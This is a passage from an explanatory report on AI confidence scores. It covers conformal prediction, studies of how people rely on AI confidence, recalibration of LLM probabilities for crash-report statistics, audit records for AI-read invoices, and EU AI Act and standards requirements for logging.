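In repeated simulations, the simple rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time. The stricter rule did so about 5% of the time with roughly 100 labels, and less than 1% of the time when each benchmark had its own threshold. The simulations drew all their cases from the same two benchmarks, so they don't show how well a threshold would work on a new kind of document.

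### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses checked cases to give a guarantee about new ones, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. It returns a list of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. Suppose that a decision model chooses between "pay", "ask the supplier" and "reject", and the company wants the right decision to be on the list at least 90% of the time:

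1. The company takes 99 invoices for which it knows the right decision. For each one, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that decision.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. With n invoices and a permitted failure rate α, it takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new invoice, it calculates the same score for every option and keeps the options whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

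If the cutoff is 0.88, every option with a probability of at least 0.12 stays on the list. For an invoice with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, "pay" and "ask the supplier" stay, so a person decides. For one with probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, only "pay" stays, and the software can proceed.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new invoice resembles the old ones, the score of its right decision is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that this score is among the 90 smallest, which puts the right decision on the list. Poor probabilities make the lists longer, but the guarantee still holds.

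The method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they were all drawn at random from one pile. A new invoice template or the way the company collects its checked invoices can violate this assumption. If people check only the invoices that the software escalates, the checked cases will be harder than the rest, so the company needs a random sample that includes invoices paid automatically.

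The guarantee is also an average over all invoices, including those that go to a person. If half the invoices get a list with one option, and every failure falls in that half, 20% of the automatic decisions will be wrong. Limiting errors among accepted answers takes a different procedure. Rao and Callison-Burch cite one by Jung, Brahman and Choi, which uses checked cases to set a cascade's threshold to guarantee a level of agreement with human judges.

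### What people do with confidence

People who use a chatbot usually see only its wording, and they judge its reliability poorly from that. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right without seeing a confidence number. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence calculated from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

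The researchers then varied the explanations. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" made people less confident, as they should. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To see whether better wording would help, the researchers selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Yet participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

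Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested numeric probabilities directly. Groups of 20 people solved ten problems each with help from an AI system that was right on six of them. On visual puzzles, people who saw the probability of every option got 60.5% right, which was not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer. On logic questions from a law school admission test, the probabilities didn't help at all:

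| Shown with the AI's answer | Kept right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than people who saw only the AI's answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers. They would have scored higher, at 60%, by accepting every answer. The language model's explanations probably helped because readers can check the steps of a logical argument, whereas many of the questions in Steyvers and colleagues' test needed specialist knowledge that the readers didn't have. With only 20 people per group, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

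On the visual puzzles, a simple rule would have made better use of the AI's probabilities than the people who saw them did. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time. The researchers calculated this figure afterwards from the same responses, so the rule needs to be tested on new ones.

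The way confidence is shown also changes how people behave. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which answered half of them wrong. A single score for the whole response lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more often. Highlighting uncertain words made them agree with it more. Scores for each step of the reasoning made people less likely to check the answer on the web. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately didn't select for good confidence scores, so the experiment tested typical ones, and better scores might have more effect.

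High AI confidence can also make people surer of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their confidence differed only about half as much between correct and incorrect AI advice.

These results affect the cost calculation, which assumed that a reviewer catches every error. If a reviewer catches only a share r of them, accepting is cheaper when

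```
c > 1 − review cost / (r × error cost)
```

Checking all 60 totals, 15 of which are wrong, costs $180. Catching every error would prevent $300 in losses, so the check is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 60% of the errors. Every group in the logic test corrected fewer than half. Some reviewers will do far better, because comparing a total with the printed page is much easier than solving a logic problem, and radiologists outscored every model in RadLE 2.0. A company can measure the share its reviewers catch by mixing a few invoices with known errors into the review queue.

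### Statistics from AI labels

A company or a researcher may care less about any one answer than about a total, such as how many documents mention a particular problem. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) studied such totals using police reports of road crashes in Texas. The officer's written account often includes details missing from the rest of the report, such as a driver falling asleep or using a phone, because the form has no field for them or the officer left the field blank.

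The researchers gave Jev 195,857 of these accounts, with 27 questions about each, at a cost of about $30. They based their statewide estimates on a random sample of 150,000. Sixteen of the questions asked whether the account mentioned a particular factor, such as alcohol or a vehicle defect. Three trained coders then labelled 400 accounts without seeing Jev's answers, producing 2,416 usable judgments. The coders recorded what each account stated, so the study measures how well Jev reads the accounts, not what caused the crashes.

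#### Why the total was too high

If probabilities are calibrated, their average is an estimate of how common something is. Across the 16 factors, Jev's average probability was 4.8%, but the human judgments, weighted to match the full sample, gave 2.7%. Adding up the probabilities would have overstated the total by almost 80%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023. An average error of 2.3 percentage points is large when the quantity itself is 2.7%, though it would look excellent for invoice totals. Jev's probabilities weren't extreme enough. Jev gave many accounts that clearly didn't mention a factor a few per cent instead of almost zero, and these small excesses added up because such accounts are so common.

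Rounding made this worse. Jev returned probabilities in steps of 0.01, and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. The average probability therefore can't fall below 1%, so if only one account in a thousand mentions a factor, the estimate is at least ten times too high. This affected mentions of pregnancy most, with an average probability of 1.18% although only about 0.12% of accounts had a probability above 0.5.

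Another way to estimate the total is to count the accounts with a probability above 0.5. The error then depends on precision, the share of flagged accounts that mention the factor, and recall, the share of accounts mentioning it that Jev flags:

```
flagged total / true total = recall / precision
```

Over all 16 factors, precision was 0.902 and recall was 0.915, so false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. They often didn't cancel out for individual factors, and the count was about 3.4 times too high for unworn seat belts and about 44% too low for vehicle defects.

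#### Recalibration

Rafe and Das corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling for yes-or-no answers is the special case in which the line passes through zero. Their estimates for all the factors together give

```
corrected log-odds = −0.82 + 1.63 × returned log-odds
```

The correction changes a probability of 0.01 to about 0.0002, 0.10 to 0.01, 0.50 to 0.31 and 0.90 to 0.94. The researchers repeatedly fitted it on half of the accounts and tested it on the other half. ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Labelling took each coder only about three and a half hours.

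Eleven factors had enough positive labels for a correction of their own, and all of them improved except vehicle defects. The other five factors were too rare in the labelled accounts, so the researchers could correct them only with the shared line, which may not suit them.

The language models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the same accounts and stated their own probabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 classified the accounts most accurately, with an F1 score of 0.967 compared with 0.908 for Jev, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 was slightly worse than Jev's. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest F1 score, 0.885, but an ECE of only 0.003. A researcher who chose the most accurate model would still have had to recalibrate its probabilities before adding them up.

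#### How much a person has to check

An ordinary limit on the error rate is useless for rare factors. A system that always answered "no" would be wrong only 2.7% of the time, so it would meet a 5% limit without finding anything. Rafe and Das therefore calculated a review budget, which is the share of flagged accounts left for a person to read. They ranked the flagged accounts by probability and accepted as many as possible from the top while keeping at least 90% of the accepted ones right.

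| Factor | Precision | Recall | Flagged accounts to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Vehicle defect | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Alcohol | 0.88 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Medical episode | 0.78 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Seat belt not worn | 0.29 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Driving the wrong way | 0.42 | 0.68 | 72% |
| All 16 factors together | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.8% |

If an agency applied the overall budget of 0.8% to wrong-way driving, most of the alarms it accepted would be false. The overall figure also excludes 49 judgments on which the coders were unsure or disagreed. It rises to 6.9% if all of these are counted as errors by Jev.

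The data can also be incomplete with a budget of 0%. Jev missed 46% of the accounts that mentioned a vehicle defect, and a person who reads only flagged accounts won't find the ones it missed. An agency that needs a complete count also has to check a random sample of the accounts that Jev didn't flag.

#### Adding the results to official records

The researchers compared the accounts with the fields on the report form for nine factors. The forms attributed 28,057 injury and fatal crashes a year to these factors. Adding the corrected probabilities for crashes where the form didn't record the factor raised the total by 10,747. The count for phone use had the largest relative increase, from 732 crashes a year to 2,066.

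That increase is probably too large overall. The researchers fitted their correction on all the labelled accounts, then applied it only to crashes where the form didn't mention the factor. In that group, the coders confirmed 59% of Jev's flags, compared with 99% where the form also mentioned the factor. A correction that is right for all crashes will therefore tend to overstate how often the factor was present in this group.

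The increase is also more reliable for some factors than for others. The coders confirmed 90% of the extra flags for phone use but only 15% of those for seat belts. A road-safety agency would have good reason to look again at phone use, but most of the extra seat-belt cases are Jev's errors.

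## What must be kept so that an answer can be audited later?

Auditing an answer means finding out what the system read, what it returned, why the software accepted it and whether it was right. The audit may take place months after a payment. By then the company may have changed the model, the prompt and the threshold, so the auditor has to rely on what the company stored at the time.

### A full record for one invoice

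The company might store this record for the date and total of the Lindqvist invoice (the versions and names are invented):

```
{
  "read_at": "2026-03-06T09:14:22Z",
  "model": "example-model-2026-02-11",
  "input": {"file": "lindqvist-0417.pdf", "sha256": "9f2c..."},
  "prompt_version": "invoice-prompt-14",
  "schema_version": "invoice-schema-6",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 800, "schema_enforced": true},
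  "raw_output": "(the model's full text, unchanged)",
  "confidence_method": "stated with the answer, 0 to 1, not recalibrated",
  "threshold": {"accept_from": 0.90, "rule": "review-3", "approved_by": "head of accounts"},
  "fields": {
    "date":  {"value": "2026-03-04", "confidence": 0.70, "action": "sent to clerk 12",
              "override": "none", "outcome": "confirmed by clerk 12"},
    "total": {"value": 1250.00, "confidence": 0.95, "action": "accepted",
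              "override": "none", "outcome": "not checked"}
  }
}
```

The `sha256` entry is a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so an auditor can confirm that the PDF in the archive is the one the model read.

| Entry | Question it answers | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Which model gave the answer, and when? | Whether the company's tests of a model apply to this answer |
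| Input | What did the model read? | Whether the mistake was already on the invoice |
| Prompt and schema versions | What did the company ask for, and which answers did it allow? | Whether the model could have left the total empty |
| Settings | How did the model generate its text? | Whether a length limit cut the answer short |
| Raw output | What exactly did the model write? | Whether the model or the company's own software made the mistake |
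| Parsed answer | What did the accounting software receive? | Which value the company acted on |
| Confidence, with its method and scale | How sure was the system, and in what sense? | Whether 0.95 stood for a probability |
| Threshold | Which rule applied that day? | Whether the software followed the rule, and who approved it |
| Action | What happened to the answer next? | Whether anyone saw the total before the payment |
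| Human override | Who changed the answer, and from what? | Whether an error came from the system or the reviewer |
| Outcome | Was the answer right, and how does the company know? | Whether the system's confidence was justified |

The raw output is especially useful when an error may have occurred after the model answered. Suppose the company paid Lindqvist Paper €1.25 instead of €1,250. The model may have correctly copied "1.250,00" as text, which the company's software then misread, or it may have written 1.25 itself. The parsed answer is the same in both cases, but a better model would help only in the second.

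A company that recalibrates an AI system's confidence numbers should keep each original number, the corrected number and the version of the rule used to correct it. The original is needed to fit a new rule later, because some recalibration methods, such as isotonic regression, can turn several original values into the same corrected one.

The record must also include the source of the outcome. A clerk's confirmation of the date is weaker evidence than a match with the supplier's own statement, since reviewers miss errors. Nobody has checked the total yet, so the record must mark it as unchecked to distinguish it from a total that someone checked and found right.

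Much of this information also belongs in published test reports, as the checklists described earlier recommend, but a company needs to keep it for every answer. It can store each prompt and schema once and refer to it by version number.

A supplier may provide only part of the record needed for an audit. In an example from Box's documentation, the system reads a document and returns the title "Albert Einstein" with a confidence of 0.875 and the type "Resume" with a confidence of 0.5. The response includes the time and the model's name, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no dated version. The customer has to add the threshold, the action, any override and the outcome.

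The customer also has to store the scores, since Box doesn't keep them. Repeating the request later would produce a new score, possibly from a different model. Box labels each score LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, but warns that its suggested thresholds can change, so a customer who stores only the label may be unable to tell later what range of scores that label covered.

### Errors among accepted answers

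Even complete records can mislead if the company checks outcomes only for doubtful answers. Suppose the system reads 10,000 invoice totals a month, and people review the 2,000 with a confidence below 0.90. They find 400 errors but miss another 400 among the 8,000 totals that the software accepts without review.

The true accuracy is 92%, but the company would get 80% if it used only the reviewed totals and 96% if it counted every unreviewed total as right.

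Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. After a year, the company has outcomes for 24,000 reviewed totals and none for the accepted ones. It can't test calibration or fit a recalibration rule above 0.90, the range where it pays without checking. The company will learn of some errors anyway, but they won't be representative. A supplier who receives €1.25 instead of €1,250 will complain, while one who receives €12,500 may not.

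Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their examples was bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The problem is easier to solve for invoices, because the company can still check any it has accepted.

### How many accepted answers to check

The company should have people check a random sample of the accepted totals as well as all the doubtful ones. To estimate the error rate among accepted totals, it can calculate the sample size with the usual formula for a proportion:

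```
n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²
```

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 457. At the earlier price of $3 per check, this costs about $1,370.

In the example, about 23 of the 457 sampled totals would be wrong. Each sampled total represents 17.5 accepted totals (8,000 / 457), so the company would estimate about 400 errors among the 8,000 accepted totals. Adding the 400 errors that reviewers found gives 800 in 10,000, the true error rate of 8%.

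A smaller sample may be enough to show that the error rate is below a limit, L. If the true rate were exactly L, the chance of finding no errors in n random totals would be (1 − L)ⁿ. The company chooses n to make this chance at most 5%:

```
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L)
```

| Limit on the error rate | Checks needed if none finds an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one of the checks finds an error, the company needs 473 checks instead of 299 to support the 1% limit. It should decide in advance how many checks to make and how many errors to allow, because checking until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. As the last row shows, a company that relies on a confidence of 0.999 needs about 3,000 checked answers at that level, with no errors, to verify it.

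Software should choose the sample with random numbers, and the record should include each invoice's chance of selection. The company can then check a larger share of its biggest payments and correct for that larger share in its estimates. The person checking should read the total from the page before seeing the system's answer, since people may otherwise accept the answer without checking it.

### What EU law requires

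The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. A bank that used AI to assess applicants for personal loans would therefore have duties under the articles below. The company in the example probably would not, because reading invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's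 *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, wrongly presents these four items as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

The other relevant articles concern what the people who use a system know about it:

- *Article 13* requires instructions for use. They must give the system's expected accuracy and the metrics behind it. Where relevant, they must also explain how to interpret the output and how to collect, store and interpret the logs.
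- *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

None of these four articles requires a system to return a confidence score or a company to store one, and none mentions calibration. A provider could declare that its system is 95% accurate without saying how often answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right.

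The articles may still require confidence records indirectly. If a bank's software uses a score to decide which loan applications a person sees, anyone monitoring the system or interpreting its output would probably need that score and an explanation of what it means. No authority has enforced the articles yet, so this reading is untested.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For systems already on the market by then, the duties apply only after a significant change in design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

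Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Providers also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027.

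### Standards and a stricter sector

Technical standards should eventually make the logging duty more specific. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for the Act, authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that in June 2026 the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was at the public comment stage.

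According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international draft describes common requirements for logging and an information model of what the logs contain and how it fits together. The European draft covers how to choose which events to log, what to log for monitoring, and what to put in the instructions for use, according to the German engineering association VDE. Both drafts link logging to risk management. A company would first work out what could go wrong, such as a confident misreading of a total, and then decide which events would reveal it.

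In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations document their test data and metrics, the limits of a system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. NIST also recommends monitoring the system in use, but doesn't prescribe a record for each answer.

Draft rules for medicine manufacturing go further and mention confidence scores explicitly. European inspectors drafted *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, when a manufacturer tests a model that classifies or predicts, the system should, where applicable, log the confidence score for every result. The model also needs a suitable threshold, and the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" when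 confidence is very low.

The draft also requires manufacturers to record when and how many times they used the test data. Staff who have seen these data must not train the same model unless they are paired with a colleague who hasn't. After any change to the model or the process around it, manufacturers must assess whether to test again. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well that process worked.

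The draft requires score logging only for tests, not for daily use. It also excludes language models from critical uses and covers only models that return identical outputs for identical inputs. The requirement for identical outputs would probably exclude Jev too, because its probabilities often change slightly when a caller repeats a question. The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering the exclusion of language models after comments from industry, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) notes that the draft was still not in force in August.

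### Shared formats for test results

Researchers who evaluate models already have formats for recording much of this information. Logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, record the model and settings, along with the input, output, reference answer and score for each question, according to the institute's *Log Files*. Anyone with the log can export the configuration and run the test again.

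To save space, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A tester who wants the exact request behind every answer has to turn on full logging. A company whose own software has a similar default might find that it has no raw output for a disputed invoice.

When someone edits a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and adds the new one with the editor's name and reason. A company can record overrides of a system's answers the same way. If a clerk's correction replaces the system's 1.25 with 1,250, the error disappears from the record, and the system will look more accurate than it was.

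*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for results from different testing tools, leaderboards and papers. Its collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The platform that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of the results. On average across the 31 source formats, weighted equally, only 23% of results include a temperature setting.

Such details can change a score considerably. LLaMA 65B had two published scores on the MMLU exam questions, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers had used different software. In another case, Pythia models scored zero on a reasoning test in the official results, but low scores above zero in a rerun. The stored outputs showed that the official answers were empty. Without those outputs, the zeros would have looked like wrong answers.

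The format has an optional file for individual answers, with fields for the input, the output and whether the answer was right. It has no top-level field for confidence and doesn't allow users to add one. A tester could record confidence in the general metadata field, but others might use a different name or scale there, which would make the records difficult to combine.

Missing information can also turn into false information. If an answer has no numeric score, one of the project's conversion programs gives it a score of zero and marks it wrong. In a company's records, the same rule would record every unchecked invoice total as an error.

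Batzner and colleagues don't allow changes to a record once it is in the collection. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record and links it to the old one. Earlier analyses therefore remain reproducible, even if they used a figure that later turned out to be wrong.

### How analysts and climate scientists document confidence

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and authors for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, follow a 2010 guidance note. Both documents separate how likely something is from how strong the evidence for that judgment is. They use "confidence" for the strength of the evidence, so the 0.95 for the Lindqvist total corresponds to what they call likelihood.

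The directive assigns probability ranges to likelihood phrases, such as 80% to 95% for "very likely". Analysts base their confidence on the quantity and quality of their sources and on their understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They also write a "traceable account" explaining how they reached their rating.

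A record also has to include the scale used, because the two scales describe the same probability differently. A 60% chance is "likely" under the directive, where the term covers 55% to 80%, but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale, where that phrase covers 33% to 66%.

A confidence record for an AI system usually contains only a likelihood. Suppose a system reads the totals on two invoices and gives each a confidence of 0.95. The first invoice uses a template for which the company has checked 2,000 totals at this confidence and found 95% of them right. The second is from a new supplier and uses an unfamiliar template. The company has good evidence that 0.95 is accurate for the first total and almost none for the second, but the two records look the same.

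A second entry could give how many cases of the same type have been checked. The company could add other facts it can verify, such as the quality of the scan and whether the total matches the purchase order. These are safer to rely on than a model's account of its evidence, which may not describe how the model arrived at the number.

### Storage, privacy and checks in name only

Storage for invoices costs little. If a record takes 5 kilobytes and a scan takes 500, then 10,000 invoices a month need about 5 gigabytes, nearly all of it for scans that the company probably archives anyway. Tasks with many steps need more space. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes. Part of the reason was that they repeated the same messages for each call to the model. Storing each message once and compressing the files made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

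Recreating results later can cost far more than storing them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests in their collection would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices, and the new results might differ from the old ones.

Privacy is a more difficult problem because invoices can contain names, addresses and bank details, and each extra copy can leak. The company can keep the scan in one restricted archive and put only a reference to it and its hash in the record. Later it can delete the scan and the raw output but keep the confidence, outcome and versions, which are enough to measure calibration.

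After that, nobody can compare the reading with the page. The company therefore has to base the deletion date on when its audits happen. If an auditor might question a March payment the following January, keeping records for six months is too short.

A complete record can also document a check that never really took place. A clerk who clicks "confirm" without looking at the invoice leaves the same entry as one who compares every digit. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter's warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Such awareness is hard to document, because a record that a clerk completed a training course doesn't show whether the clerk was paying attention when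 a particular total appeared.

Patterns across many records are more revealing. In the example above, 20% of the totals below the threshold were wrong. A reviewer who caught every error would find nothing to correct in a random batch of 20 such totals only about 1% of the time. If a clerk has confirmed hundreds in a row, perhaps in a few seconds each, the clerk is almost certainly missing errors. An auditor can detect this only if the company has recorded who reviewed each total, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed.
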